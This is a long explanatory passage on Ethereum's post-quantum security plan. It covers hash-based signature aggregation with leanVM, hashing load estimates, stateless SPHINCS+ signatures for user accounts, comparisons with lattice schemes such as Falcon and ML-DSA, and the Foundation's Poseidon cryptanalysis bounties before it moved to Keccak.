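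In Shukla and colleagues' draft, aggregators do this work. They are computers whose owners volunteer them for it. Each validator sends its vote over one of several subnetworks, and an aggregator collects the votes that share the same message and proves them together. Since checking a proof is a computation, leanVM can also prove that it has checked two earlier proofs, which lets aggregators merge their results. Finally, the block's proposer combines the proofs for up to eight different messages into one.

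The size of a proof hardly depends on the number of votes. Shukla and colleagues report about 185 KiB for 125 signatures and 227 KiB for 1,000. At 1.17 KiB each, 125 signatures take up 146 KiB, so the proof is larger than the signatures it replaces. For 1,000 signatures, it saves about four fifths of the space. Drake and colleagues first estimated 2 to 3 megabytes per proof, so the technique has improved a great deal in little more than a year.

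Proving 1,000 signatures took 11 seconds on a machine with two cores, 3.7 seconds with eight and 2.6 seconds with 16. Coratger and colleagues report proving about 1,000 signatures a second on an Apple M4 Max, a fast consumer processor, and merging two proofs in less than a second. Both sets of measurements date from June 2026, when the Foundation still planned to use Poseidon, so they are only a rough guide to leanVM's speed with Keccak. They still show why the draft separates aggregators from ordinary validators. Many people run validators on small home computers, which could not produce these proofs in time but can easily check them.

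This division of work makes the network dependent on a smaller group, the aggregators. If they stopped working or left out certain votes, blocks might not become final. The draft does not yet include any payment for them. A flaw in leanVM could do more damage, since a false proof would let an attacker invent votes without forging any signatures. According to the draft, leanVM currently offers about 124 bits of security against ordinary computers and 62 against quantum ones, slightly less than the 128 and 64 that its designers want. Longer hash values would be one way to reach those targets.

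### How much hashing the votes require

Ivezic, in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (2026), estimates the work from the 898,286 validators active on 15 August 2026:

$$\frac{898{,}286}{32} \approx 28{,}000 \text{ votes per slot}$$

$$28{,}000 \times 160 \approx 4.5 \text{ million hashes per slot}$$

$$\frac{4.5 \text{ million}}{12 \text{ seconds}} \approx 374{,}000 \text{ hashes per second}$$

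This is nearly twice Buterin's estimate of 200,000 and about three quarters of the 500,000 Keccak-f operations a second that leanVM can prove, according to Danga.

The figure of 160 hashes per signature comes from Drake and colleagues, who counted Poseidon2 operations. For Keccak-256 with the current leanXMSS settings, a rough count gives 122 operations for the chains, 32 for the tree, about a dozen to hash the 46 chain ends together, and one for the message. The total is about 167 per signature, or 390,000 a second for the whole network. Switching to Keccak-256 therefore changes the estimate little, if the developers keep similar settings.

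Its weakest assumption is that provers can spread the work evenly over all twelve seconds. Votes take time to arrive, and the next proposer needs the finished proof before building a block. If aggregators had only three seconds, together they would have to prove about 1.5 million hashes a second. At the speed Shukla and colleagues measured, 28 machines with 16 cores each could prove 28,000 signatures in 2.6 seconds, not counting the time to merge the results. But the network would also need several aggregators to cover the same votes in case one failed, and each would repeat the work.

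Ivezic's calculation leaves out the computation needed to merge proofs. It also excludes users' transactions, blobs and the hashing of Ethereum's own records, all of which would need separate proofs if developers carried out the full plan. The four-second slot that Drake and colleagues discuss would triple the calculated rate to 1.1 million hashes a second if each validator still voted once every 32 slots.

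However, the number of validators could fall even if the amount of staked ether did not. Since 2025 a single validator has been able to earn rewards on up to 2,048 ETH, but the average stake per validator is still below 50 ETH. If large operators merged more of their validators, there would be fewer votes to prove.

### Signatures for user accounts

leanXMSS is a poor fit for ordinary users. They sign at irregular times, sometimes from a phone and a laptop that share one key, and they may restore a wallet years later from a few written words. No slot number tells the wallet which leaf to use, and a restored wallet would not know which leaves it had already spent.

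SPHINCS+, which NIST has standardised as SLH-DSA, avoids the problem because it is stateless, meaning it needs no record of earlier signatures. The wallet hashes the message with a random value, and the result picks one key from a very large collection. Two messages may occasionally pick the same key, so the keys at this level have to remain secure after a few uses.

Each key consists of several small trees of secret values. The message determines which secret the wallet reveals from each tree, along with that secret's path. If a key has eight trees of 65,536 secrets each, then after one signature a random message has a one in $2^{128}$ chance of selecting only secrets that are already public. After two signatures, the chance is about one in $2^{120}$. Security declines gradually, whereas reusing a leaf in XMSS can be immediately dangerous.

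SPHINCS+ stacks one or more layers of XMSS trees above these few-time keys, and each layer signs the one below it. The trees contain one-time keys, but each key always signs the same value, so reusing it reveals nothing new. The wallet can rebuild the trees it needs from its seed, and the account's public key contains the root of the top tree.

*SPHINCS minus*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, adapts the scheme so that a contract can check signatures cheaply. Ethereum charges for computation in units of gas, and a plain transfer of ether costs 21,000. The proposal includes these versions:

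| Version | Signature size | Gas to check | Hashes to create a key and sign once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft NIST settings, SHA-2 | 3,856 bytes | 142,000 | 1.07 billion |
| Same settings, Keccak-256 | 3,856 bytes | 94,000 | 1.07 billion |
| C13, for laptops | 3,704 bytes | 127,000 | 4.3 million |
| C12, for hardware wallets | 6,512 bytes | 276,000 | 36,600 |

Of the two versions that differ only in their hash function, the one using Keccak-256 costs a third less gas, because Ethereum's contracts have a cheap built-in instruction for it. These gas figures cover only verifying the signature. Sending it adds roughly 16 gas per byte, which would bring the cheapest version to about 156,000 gas, more than seven times the cost of a plain transfer.

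A signature that takes little computation to check can still be slow to make. Signing with C12 takes the fewest hashes, but it still took 47.5 seconds on the security chip of a Ledger Nano S+, a common hardware wallet. Signing with the versions that use the draft NIST settings takes about a billion hashes and requires a powerful laptop or dedicated equipment.

These savings are possible because the designs limit how many times a key can sign. Standard SLH-DSA allows $2^{64}$ signatures, the draft NIST settings allow $2^{24}$, and the proposal's own versions allow between $2^{14}$ and $2^{20}$. Even the lowest limit, 16,384, is probably enough for most people. Only about one active address in a thousand makes more than 431 transactions a year, and at that rate a key would last 38 years. An exchange's busiest account would need a higher limit or new keys at regular intervals.

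In the longer term, accounts could use the same kind of compression as validators. Under *EIP-8288*, a draft by Buterin and Coratger (2026), each transaction would state which signature it depends on, and computers outside the blockchain would check the signatures and produce a combined proof of the result. A block would be valid only if it included that proof. *SPHINCS minus* puts the charge for each signature under this arrangement at 3,000 gas. It assumed that the compressed version, leanSPHINCS, would need a hash designed for SNARKs, an assumption that the Foundation's choice of Keccak now calls into question. As of mid-November, the draft still had no reference implementation, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-8288 Draft Omits leanPCS From Signature Plan* (2026).

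### Commitments for blobs

Merkle trees can also replace the KZG commitments that tie a publisher to the contents of a blob. Ethereum already extends each blob to twice its length by the polynomial method described above and cuts the result into 128 pieces of 2,048 bytes. Any 64 pieces are enough to recover the whole blob, so validators who find that randomly chosen pieces are available can be confident that the rest is recoverable. Each piece currently comes with a 48-byte KZG proof. The publisher would instead build a Merkle tree over the 128 pieces and publish its root, and each piece would come with a path of seven hashes, or 224 bytes.

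The extra 176 bytes are small compared with a 2,048-byte piece. The harder problem is that a Merkle root commits to the pieces without proving that they come from the same blob. A dishonest publisher could fill the tree with unrelated data, and people who collected different sets of 64 pieces would then reconstruct different blobs. KZG prevents this by proving that every piece lies on one committed polynomial. A hash-based system needs an additional proof that the publisher extended the data correctly, using the same kind of random checks as leanVM. Rollups would also need a new way to confirm the value of a blob's polynomial at a chosen point. Their contracts use KZG for this, and a Merkle path can only prove what the pieces contain.

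Hash-based commitments would eliminate the secret left over from KZG's setup ceremony, because their public parameters contain no hidden value that a quantum computer could recover.

This part of the plan is less developed than the part for validators' signatures. In the Ethereum Foundation's roadmap, post-quantum blobs come one upgrade after post-quantum votes, and the matching method for random sampling comes later still. The roadmap describes the role of combined proofs in the data layer as an open question. On 24 November, the day the Foundation recommended Keccak-256, researchers on ethresear.ch were still discussing how to prove such sampling schemes secure.

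## Why hashes were preferred to lattices and other post-quantum methods

Some post-quantum signatures are smaller than hash-based ones, and the leading ones use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. *Falcon Signatures*, an introduction for Ethereum developers, describes the lattice scheme Falcon as a candidate for validators' attestations in the Beam chain, the redesign of the consensus layer that preceded lean Ethereum.

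### The five families

Cryptographers usually divide post-quantum methods into five families: hash-based, lattice-based, code-based, multivariate and isogeny-based. *Post Quantum Cryptography*, a survey by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, uses this list.

Code-based methods rely on the difficulty of removing errors from a message when the error-correcting code is disguised. Robert McEliece proposed the original encryption scheme in 1978. It has resisted attack well, but its public keys take up hundreds of kilobytes, and few code-based signature schemes are practical.

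Multivariate schemes rely on the difficulty of solving large systems of quadratic equations. Some have signatures of only about 100 bytes, but their public keys take up tens of kilobytes. Isogeny-based schemes rely on the difficulty of finding hidden maps between elliptic curves, which is a different problem from the one Shor's algorithm solves. In one of them, SQIsign, a public key and a signature together take up little more than 200 bytes.

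Multivariate and isogeny-based cryptography have both had sudden failures. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a multivariate finalist in NIST's competition, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an isogeny-based encryption scheme that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on one processor core. The SIKE attack does not work on SQIsign, an isogeny-based signature scheme, although AI-assisted research has produced results on the problem SQIsign relies on. Experts had reviewed Rainbow and SIKE for years before these attacks, which makes it hard to recommend either family for keys that may have to last for decades.

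### What lattice signatures assume

Adding and subtracting whole copies of the arrows (12, 11) and (7, 7) produces the points of a lattice. For example, five copies of the second arrow minus three of the first give (−1, 2), which is much shorter than either. Finding such short combinations is easy in two dimensions, but in many hundreds of dimensions the best known methods take exponential time, even on a quantum computer.

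ML-DSA, known as Dilithium before NIST standardised it, has a private key made of two lists of small numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The public key contains a table of random numbers $A$ and the result

$$t = As_1 + s_2 \pmod q$$

Without $s_2$, anyone could recover $s_1$ from $t$ with school algebra. The small errors in $s_2$ turn this into a hard problem called Module-LWE. To sign, the owner picks a random short list $y$, hashes a rounded version of $Ay$ together with the message to get a challenge $c$, and publishes $z = y + cs_1$. A checker computes $Az - ct$, which equals $Ay - cs_2$. Since $cs_2$ is small, this is close enough to $Ay$ to reproduce the challenge. The owner discards any $z$ that would reveal anything about $s_1$ and tries again. Forging a signature means finding a short solution to equations in $A$, a problem called Module-SIS.

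Falcon follows a different blueprint, as Boudgoust and Takahashi (2023) explain. The owner hashes the message to a value $t$ and must find a short pair $(s_1, s_2)$ that satisfies

$$s_1 + hs_2 = t \pmod q$$

where $h$ is the public key. Suppose $q = 101$, $h = 37$ and $t = 60$. Anyone can see that (60, 0) works, but it is not short. The pair (−4, −1) also works, because $-4 - 37 = -41$, which is 60 modulo 101. In Falcon-512, polynomials with 512 coefficients replace the single numbers. The private key is a set of short vectors that helps the owner find a short answer for any message, and the scheme is secure only if $h$ does not reveal them.

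The table compares key and signature sizes in bytes, using the smallest standard settings for the lattice schemes:

| Scheme | Family | Public key | Signature | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, in use now | Elliptic curve | 48 | 96 | 144 |
| Falcon-512 | Lattice | 897 | 666 | 1,563 |
| leanXMSS, largest published version | Hash | 52 | 3,112 | 3,164 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattice | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,732 |
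| SLH-DSA, draft NIST settings | Hash | 32 | 3,856 | 3,888 |
| SLH-DSA-128s, standard | Hash | 32 | 7,856 | 7,888 |

a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* describes SLH-DSA signatures as several times larger than ML-DSA's. That is right for the standard version, but if the user accepts a limit of $2^{24}$ signatures and has to send the key as well, the difference almost disappears. ML-DSA does better when an account stores its key on the blockchain once and sends only signatures afterwards.

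Falcon has a much clearer advantage over the hash-based schemes for accounts than for validators, because the 1.17 KiB version of leanXMSS that leanVM used in mid-2026 takes up less space than a Falcon signature with its key. Hawk, a newer lattice scheme that Blockstream's *Lattice signatures for Bitcoin* studies alongside Dilithium and Falcon, also has a clear advantage for accounts.

Falcon is compact but difficult to implement safely. Signing requires random numbers from a precise bell-shaped distribution, and the usual way to generate them uses floating-point arithmetic, which processors can round differently. Mistakes in this step can leak the private key. Programmers can emulate this arithmetic with integers, but that makes signing slower. A commenter on *Falcon as an Ethereum Transaction Signature* prefers Dilithium because it avoids this sampling, and describes the tradeoff as "slightly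 larger keys/sigs". However, a Dilithium key and signature together are 2.4 times the size of Falcon's.

### The case for relying on a hash alone

Practical signature schemes hash the message before signing it. ML-DSA does so to get $c$, and Falcon to get $t$. If an attacker could find a harmless message and a harmful one with the same hash, a signature on one could be used for the other. The security of ML-DSA therefore depends on both a secure hash function and hard lattice problems, while that of a hash-based scheme depends only on the hash function. In *PQC*, a discussion among Bitcoin developers, conduition (2026) lists this more conservative set of assumptions first among four reasons for the developers' interest in hashes.

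A theorem also supports the preference for hashes. In 1990, John Rompel completed a proof that secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. So if any problem can give secure signatures, some one-way function can too. The theorem does not establish whether Keccak is such a function. But Ethereum already depends on Keccak, and a lattice scheme would add another way for it to fail without removing that dependence.

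Hashes also have less structure for an attacker to exploit. In ML-DSA, $A(x+y)$ equals $Ax + Ay$, much as points on an elliptic curve add up predictably. A hash $H(x+y)$ has no useful relation to $H(x)$ and $H(y)$, which is why Blockstream's *Schnorr but with vectors lattice based signatures explained* compares hashes to random blenders. Coratger and colleagues add that choosing secure settings for lattice schemes is very complex. Designers have to estimate how well the best lattice algorithms will perform in dimensions too large to test, and those algorithms still improve occasionally.

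In April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for a range of lattice problems. Experts could not rule it out for eight days, until two of them independently found an error that Chen could not fix. No comparably credible claim has been made about Keccak.

Algebraic structure does not by itself make a scheme weak. CryptoSlate says that hash-based signatures avoid the algebraic structure that quantum algorithms exploit, but that describes elliptic curves better than lattices, for which no such algorithm is known. Age doesn't settle the choice either, since researchers have used lattices in cryptography for nearly three decades, longer than Keccak has existed. The assumption argument is stronger because it holds even if lattices turn out to be safe.

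A program that checks hash-based signatures consists mostly of loops around a hash function that every execution client already contains, whereas lattice schemes also need polynomial arithmetic. The hash function can also be replaced. Before the Foundation settled on Keccak, Coratger and colleagues suggested that validators might register keys for two or three hash functions in advance, so that the network could switch quickly if one failed. This would have increased each registered key from 52 bytes to 104 or 156.

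If signatures, commitments and proofs all use the same hash function, the whole protocol depends on the security of that one function. Lattices can also do all three jobs, but lattice commitments and proofs normally use a hash function to generate the checker's random questions, and Ethereum would need one for its records anyway. A protocol that used lattices throughout would therefore depend on the security of both the lattices and a hash function.

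### How far "just hashes" is true

Combining the votes requires a SNARK, and a16z crypto argues that many hash-based SNARKs make assumptions that their name conceals. It gives three examples.

Many hash-based schemes use algebraic hashes such as Poseidon, which are far more structured than ordinary hashes and have been studied less. The Foundation avoided this problem for Ethereum by choosing Keccak.

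Many hash-based proof systems have also relied on unproven conjectures about how often a false table of values can pass the random checks. Researchers have since disproved some of the strongest conjectures. leanVM can avoid relying on unproven conjectures by using settings with fully proven security, which Coratger and colleagues report as 123 bits.

The remaining objection concerns the field, the finite set of numbers a prover computes with. In many hash-based SNARKs, the chance of accepting a false proof is roughly $n/|F|$, where $n$ is the length of the computation and $|F|$ is the number of elements in the field. With a 128-bit field and a billion steps ($2^{30}$), only about 98 bits of security remain. In a16z crypto's lattice system, the chance grows with $\log n$ instead, so almost no security is lost. leanVM compensates with a larger field of about 155 bits, which would leave 125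 bits of security by the same rough calculation.

These answers make the hash-only plan credible, but the plan is still not simple. The description "simple code" leaves out leanVM, which is far more complicated than the signatures it checks. The Ethereum Foundation is funding a $20 million project to prove mathematically that such components behave as specified, according to its post-quantum page.

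### What lattices offer that hashes do not

Lattices have the widest official support. In August 2024 NIST finalised three post-quantum standards, which *quantum resistance* lists. ML-KEM, for exchanging encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, are based on lattices, while SLH-DSA, also for signatures, uses only hashes. a16z crypto points out that ML-KEM is already the default in major browsers and messaging apps. Lattices therefore protect a large share of the world's encrypted traffic, which gives researchers a strong reason to examine them.

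Hardware makers have followed the standards, so Amazon's key-management service and the security chips in recent iPhones can sign with ML-DSA. By contrast, the fastest-signing hash-based version in *SPHINCS minus* takes most of a minute to sign on a common hardware wallet. Validators would gain little from the standards because leanXMSS doesn't exactly match any of them, but a bank that must use approved algorithms might insist on ML-DSA or standard SLH-DSA.

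Other blockchains show that lattices can work in practice. Hacken's *Falcon (FN-DSA)* reports that Algorand, a smaller blockchain, added a built-in instruction for checking Falcon signatures in September 2024.

The regularity that worries Ethereum's researchers also makes lattices more useful. With elliptic curves, several people can hold shares of one key and jointly produce a single ordinary signature, and an exchange can derive thousands of deposit addresses from one public key without exposing the private key. Hashes destroy the relations that make this possible. *PQC* (Foxen Duke and conduition, 2026) discusses an interview in which the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh said he would push for lattice-based signatures, mainly for this reason. conduition agrees that lattices show promise for such functions and hashes show none.

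Boneh's point matters less on Ethereum than on Bitcoin, because an Ethereum contract can require separate signatures from three of five people before it releases money. This works with any signature scheme, though it costs more than one joint signature and reveals how many people approved the payment.

Encryption is a harder limit for hashes, because two strangers cannot use a hash function alone to agree on a secret over a public channel with a useful margin of safety. Merkle's early method makes an eavesdropper do only about the square of the honest users' work, and later researchers proved that no method that treats the hash as a black box can do better. Ethereum's signatures and commitments do not need encryption, but the connections between its client programs do, as do proposals to hide transactions until they enter a block. Researchers on ethresear.ch were discussing a post-quantum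 replacement for the connection protocol in August 2026. Ethereum is therefore likely to use lattices for some encryption, even if ownership and consensus never depend on them.

### Combining lattice signatures

Lattice signatures have algebraic structure, but no one has found a way to combine thousands of them into one as efficiently as BLS does. Like hash-based signatures, they need a proof system for this. Aardal, Aranha and colleagues (2024) showed rigorously how to combine Falcon signatures using LaBRADOR, a lattice-based proof system.

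*Lattice-based signature aggregation*, by Nevado, Kim and Stopar, measures how well this works and compares it with an early hash-based system. The BLS column comes from a rough estimate in the discussion below their post.

| | Falcon with LaBRADOR | Hash-based signatures with a SNARK | BLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures combined | 10,000 | 8,192 | 10,000 |
| Size of result | 74 KB | 1.7 MB | 96 bytes |
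| Time to produce | 5.95 s, one thread | 5 s, four threads | 10 ms |
| Time to check | 2.65 s | 0.106 s | 1 ms |

LaBRADOR's great advantage was its small proofs. Hash-based proofs have since shrunk, and Coratger and colleagues now report merged proofs of 128 to 350 KiB, so the lattice proof is perhaps two to five times smaller rather than more than twenty times smaller.

LaBRADOR's weakness is the time it takes to check a proof, which every validator has to do. This time rises almost in proportion to the number of signatures, from 0.77 seconds for 3,000 to 2.65 for 10,000. If that continued, checking the roughly 28,000 votes in one slot would take more than seven of the slot's twelve seconds on the same laptop processor. Nevado and colleagues tried to split the work among several threads but failed, partly because each random challenge depends on the one before.

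Slow checking would also make merging proofs take more computation, because a merged proof has to show that the earlier ones were checked. But slow checking may not be a permanent limit of lattices. a16z crypto's newer system, Lattice Jolt, produces proofs under 100 KB for general computations, and its checker runs two to three times faster than the elliptic-curve version it replaces. The company has not published a test of Lattice Jolt on Ethereum's votes, so nobody can yet say whether it would beat leanVM at this task.

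Combining signatures helps less with users' transactions than with validators' votes. *Revisiting Falcon signature aggregation for PQ mempools* examines this question. If a LaBRADOR proof takes 74 KB however few signatures it covers, it saves space only when it covers more than about 111 Falcon signatures. With 200, it would replace 133 KB of signatures and save less than half of that space.

### The October 2026 exchange

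A public dispute on X in October involved these arguments. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum's Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* (2026) reports that a16z crypto had advocated lattices over an exclusively hash-based design, objecting that Ethereum's plan depends on recursive SNARKs (proofs that check other proofs), which add complexity, coordination problems and security risks.

Eli Ben-Sasson, a co-inventor of STARKs, replied that the mathematical structure of lattices could become an attractive target for increasingly capable AI systems. AI-assisted work on lattices and on Hawk lends some support to that concern. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since a16z crypto develops Lattice Jolt and Ben-Sasson leads StarkWare, whose products use hash-based proofs.

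The complexity objection supports lattices less than it seems to, because combining thousands of Falcon signatures also takes an elaborate proof system, and merging the results would also take recursion. Ethereum could avoid this complexity only by having far fewer validators vote in each slot or by accepting much more data. The objection is still a reason not to call the whole hash-based design simple just because its signatures are.

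Gabriel Shapiro, general counsel of the crypto company Delphi Labs, defended the hash-based roadmap as the most practical choice. He suggested that accounts and wallets could support lattice signatures later, if researchers showed that these resist AI-assisted attacks. Buterin endorsed this and pointed to EIP-8288, the draft for checking users' signatures outside the blockchain. A user would sign with a chosen scheme, turn the signature into a STARK on their own device and send that proof to be combined with others, so Ethereum would not need a new built-in function for each scheme. Ben-Sasson agreed that this was the right direction, according to EconoTimes.

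Under this arrangement, someone who broke Falcon could steal money from accounts that had chosen it, but could not forge other users' signatures or the validators' votes. Signature size also matters less, because the signature itself never reaches the blockchain.

Buterin had not ruled out lattices before. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Maps Out Quantum Risks as Ethereum Foundation Unveils 'Strawmap'* reports that in February he estimated that checking a hash-based signature uses about 200,000 gas, compared with 3,000 for ECDSA, and described lattice signatures as currently inefficient to check. A 15 September post on ethresear.ch was titled "Post-Quantum Lattice or Hash-Based: One Question, Two Right Answers". The roadmap similarly allows for more than one answer, with hashes for validators and a choice of schemes for accounts.

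### Which reasons apply only to Ethereum

Bitcoin has no validators and no votes to combine, but its developers have still taken hashes seriously. *Hash-Based Signatures for Bitcoin's Post-Quantum Future* (Kudinov, 2025) studies hash-based schemes for ordinary payments in detail. The arguments that hashes need fewer assumptions and have less structure apply to Bitcoin as much as to Ethereum, and would apply to any system that has to protect signatures for decades.

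Without a way to compress signatures, though, every Bitcoin node has to download each one in full, which makes Falcon's small signatures a major advantage. On Ethereum, combined proofs make signature size less important and fast checking more important. Ethereum validators also vote at regular intervals, so they don't need a stateless scheme such as SPHINCS+, which Coratger and colleagues say would take about ten times as many hashes to check.

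So the votes require a post-quantum scheme whose signatures a network can combine quickly and check with little computation, but the scheme does not have to be hash-based. Hashes currently meet these requirements better than LaBRADOR does. In the discussion below their post, Coratger and colleagues said that even the choice of signature scheme was not completely settled, and that they would have to consider any new scheme whose signatures were much easier to combine.

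## Why Poseidon was chosen first and then dropped

Ethereum's researchers first compared hashes for the validators' signatures by how fast a SNARK could prove them. *Beam call #2*, the notes of a developers' meeting in early 2025, gives figures for Plonky3, then one of the most promising proving systems. On a modern processor, Plonky3 could prove 1.75 to 2 million Poseidon2 hashes a second, but only about 30,000 BLAKE3 hashes or 4,000 Keccak hashes. Buterin estimated that Ethereum would need 200,000 a second, so only Poseidon2 was fast enough of the three.

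### Why ordinary hashes were expensive to prove

Most SNARKs calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $p$. The prover describes a computation as a list of constraints. In the most common format, each constraint is an equation that sets the product of two unknown values equal to a third. *Poseidon* (Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2021) explains that proving time grows in proportion to the number of constraints. Additions add almost no proving time, because a constraint can multiply sums of unknown values as easily as single ones.

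SHA-256 and Keccak work on bits. One of their basic operations is XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. For numbers modulo a prime, the prover has to write it as

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab$$

If both bits are 1, the result is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, as it should be. The product $ab$ takes one constraint. The prover also has to show that $a$ and $b$ are bits, since the formula isn't valid for other numbers. The constraint $a \cdot a = a$ does this, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it.

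Real hash functions apply XOR to whole words. A processor combines two 32-bit words in a single instruction, while a prover needs 32 constraints for the XOR and up to 64 more to show that each input bit is 0 or 1. The prover has to split the words into bits because no short formula in ordinary arithmetic gives the XOR of every pair of numbers. For example, 5 XOR 3 is 6 (101 and 011 give 110 in binary), while 5 XOR 1 is 4. SHA-256 repeats its mixing step 64 times, with several such operations in each, so hashing one 64-byte block takes tens of thousands of constraints.

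Storing bits also wastes space in such a system. Plonky3 and leanVM can use a prime called KoalaBear, $2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1$, in which case each bit is stored as a 31-bit number. SNARKs based on elliptic curves store each bit as a number of about 255 bits. A record of one Keccak computation that would fit into 12 KiB as plain bits grows to about 370 KiB with KoalaBear and about 3 MiB with elliptic curves.

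The privacy-focused cryptocurrency Zcash ran into this problem early. Its users had to prove that they owned a coin without revealing which one, and the proof included SHA-256 hashes. In his 2018 talk *New hash functions for Ethereum, SNARKs, and STARKs* at Ethereum's developer conference, Khovratovich said that these proofs had originally taken more than 40 seconds to create, and called for new hash functions.

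### How Poseidon avoids the cost

Grassi, Khovratovich and three other cryptographers had started designing one that autumn. They published it in 2019 as Poseidon, which adds and multiplies the same large numbers that the prover already uses, rather than working on individual bits.

The version for Merkle trees built on 255-bit numbers works on three numbers at a time. Two hold the values to hash, and the third, called the capacity, is kept out of reach of the input to protect against forgery. Each round has three steps. Poseidon adds fixed constants, raises numbers to the fifth power, and then replaces each of the three numbers with a weighted sum of all three. The first and last steps need no constraints of their own. The fifth power takes three multiplications:

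$$x \cdot x = x^2, \qquad x^2 \cdot x^2 = x^4, \qquad x^4 \cdot x = x^5$$

Poseidon applies the power to all three numbers in eight "full" rounds, split between the beginning and the end, and to only one number in the 57 "partial" rounds in between. That makes $8 \times 3 + 57 = 81$ powers, and three constraints for each gives Grassi and colleagues' published total of 243. If every round were full, the total would be 585. The full rounds protect against statistical attacks, and the partial rounds make the equations that describe the whole function more complicated while adding fewer constraints.

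Poseidon therefore replaced tens of thousands of constraints with a few hundred. A rival hash called Rescue needs 268 constraints for the same job, but took about 16 times as long as Poseidon on an ordinary processor. Poseidon is itself slow on ordinary processors. One call took 33 microseconds in the tests that Grassi and colleagues cite, while SHA-256 hashes a block in less than one microsecond. A blockchain that uses Poseidon for everything therefore gets fast proofs but slower hashing everywhere else.

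Poseidon's simple description could also help an attacker, who has fewer and shorter equations to solve than with SHA-256. The designers chose the number of rounds by estimating how many rounds the best known attacks could break and adding a margin. Many rollups and other proving systems already used Poseidon by the time the Foundation considered it for Ethereum itself, and a faster successor, Poseidon2, had come out in 2023.

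### Paying researchers to attack Poseidon

The Ethereum Foundation's *Algebraic Hashes Initiative*, a slide deck on the new kind of hash, lists reasons for caution. No standards body had approved any of these functions, developers could easily misuse them, and fewer people had studied them than had studied SHA-2 or SHA-3. In November 2024, the Foundation began the Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative to support some of the missing research. Its announced budget of $500,000 later tripled.

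George Kadianakis, Dmitry Khovratovich and Antonio Sanso run the initiative. Khovratovich is one of Poseidon's designers and would have a conflict of interest in judging attacks on it, so the designers take no part in decisions on grants and bounties. The advisory board consists of Jean-Philippe Aumasson (a designer of BLAKE2 and BLAKE3), Eli Ben-Sasson, Daira-Emma Hopwood, Daniel Lubarov and Ron Rothblum. *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026) lists the budgets and most of the results below, and Ivezic reports the events of summer 2026.

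| Programme | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties, 2025 | $130,000 | Researchers claimed ten prizes worth $69,000 |
| Collision prize | $992,000 | One team claimed the first $32,000 in April 2026; the Foundation paused the prize on 1 August |
| Bounties, 2026 | $150,000 | The Foundation verified solutions in April, May and July |
| Awards for attack papers | $90,000 | Open to papers published by the end of 2026 |
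| Research grants, 2026 | $160,000 | $20,000 to $40,000 each |

The ceilings add up to a little over $1.5 million. Ivezic's total of $1.36 million leaves out the grants. The Foundation has not published how much it actually spent.

Most of the bounties were for weakened versions with fewer rounds. In 2026 the first two prizes were $6,000 for a version with six partial rounds and $10,000 for one with eight. Contestants had to find an input and an output that both met certain conditions, which is easier than finding a full preimage. In another contest, which tested whether the output still had a detectable pattern, the record rose from seven partial rounds in early June to twelve by 27 July.

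The collision prizes were for the full version of the original Poseidon, now often called Poseidon1. They started at $32,000 for two inputs whose outputs agree in three numbers and doubled with each further number, up to $512,000 for seven, which Khovratovich counts as a full collision. The April claim is less alarming than it sounds, because three KoalaBear numbers contain about 93 bits. Plain guessing would find a match after about $2^{47}$ attempts, which a well-equipped team can make. Four numbers would take about $2^{62}$ attempts and seven about $2^{108}$. Nobody had claimed the second prize when the Foundation paused the contest.

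On 31 July, the day before the pause, researchers submitted a collision in the entire output of a Poseidon variant. They had chosen the weights in the variant's mixing step themselves, so the collision does not apply to the recommended version, but it is a warning to developers who generate their own settings.

### No break, and no settled estimate

Nobody has published a practical attack on a recommended, full-round version of Poseidon. Ivezic reports that Grassi, Rechberger and Katharina Koschatko examined several algebraic attacks and found both Poseidon and Poseidon2 secure overall. Rodríguez García (2026), in *Round skips for Poseidon*, reached a similar conclusion for one simplified attack model.

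The initiative did not produce a reliable way to calculate how much computation an attack on the full function would take. Researchers can measure an attack on six or eight partial rounds, but for the full number they need a formula, and in its call for grant proposals the Foundation describes the existing estimates as very imprecise. Researchers on a project connected with the Norwegian research institute Simula found no weakness in the settings that matter in practice, but some other settings were weaker than earlier analyses had predicted. Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm "Poseidon"* still calls the function's security "currently unclear".

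This uncertainty matters more for Ethereum than for most users of Poseidon. A rollup can replace its hash by upgrading its own software, but replacing the hash Ethereum's validators use would require new keys for all of them. A security margin that looks comfortable under one estimate might be thin under the next. Adding rounds would help, but every round makes the proofs slower, and without a good formula nobody could say how many to add.

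Poseidon2 had a more specific problem. Its designers had simplified the mixing step to make proofs faster. In February 2026 Simon-Philipp Merz and Àlex Rodríguez García of ETH Zurich published attacks that, in Khovratovich's summary, substantially erode its security margin without breaking the recommended settings. For one recommended version, they reduced the estimated computation needed for one type of collision attack by a factor of $2^{106}$, but the earlier estimate was so far above the claimed security level that the new one does not fall below it. The initiative's organisers had already discussed Poseidon2 at a retreat in October 2025, and moved the next year's bounties to Poseidon1, whose stronger mixing step rules out the most effective form of the attack.

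By changing versions, the Foundation lost some of the speed it had wanted, though Poseidon1 still took far less computation to prove than SHA-256 in a prime field. As late as May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Poseidon Short Term Grants* (2026) called Poseidon "a promising candidate" for Ethereum's own protocol.

### Buterin's refusal to build it in

Developers of privacy applications had meanwhile asked for Poseidon on the execution layer. Their contracts compute the hash in ordinary contract code, which uses a lot of gas. A precompile, a function built into every client that contracts can call cheaply, would reduce that cost. In February 2026 the developer Ameen Soleimani complained that Ethereum still had no Poseidon precompile. According to cryptonewz, he argued that Poseidon was already the "most battle-tested" hash in its field and that private transactions on Ethereum would remain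 too expensive without one.

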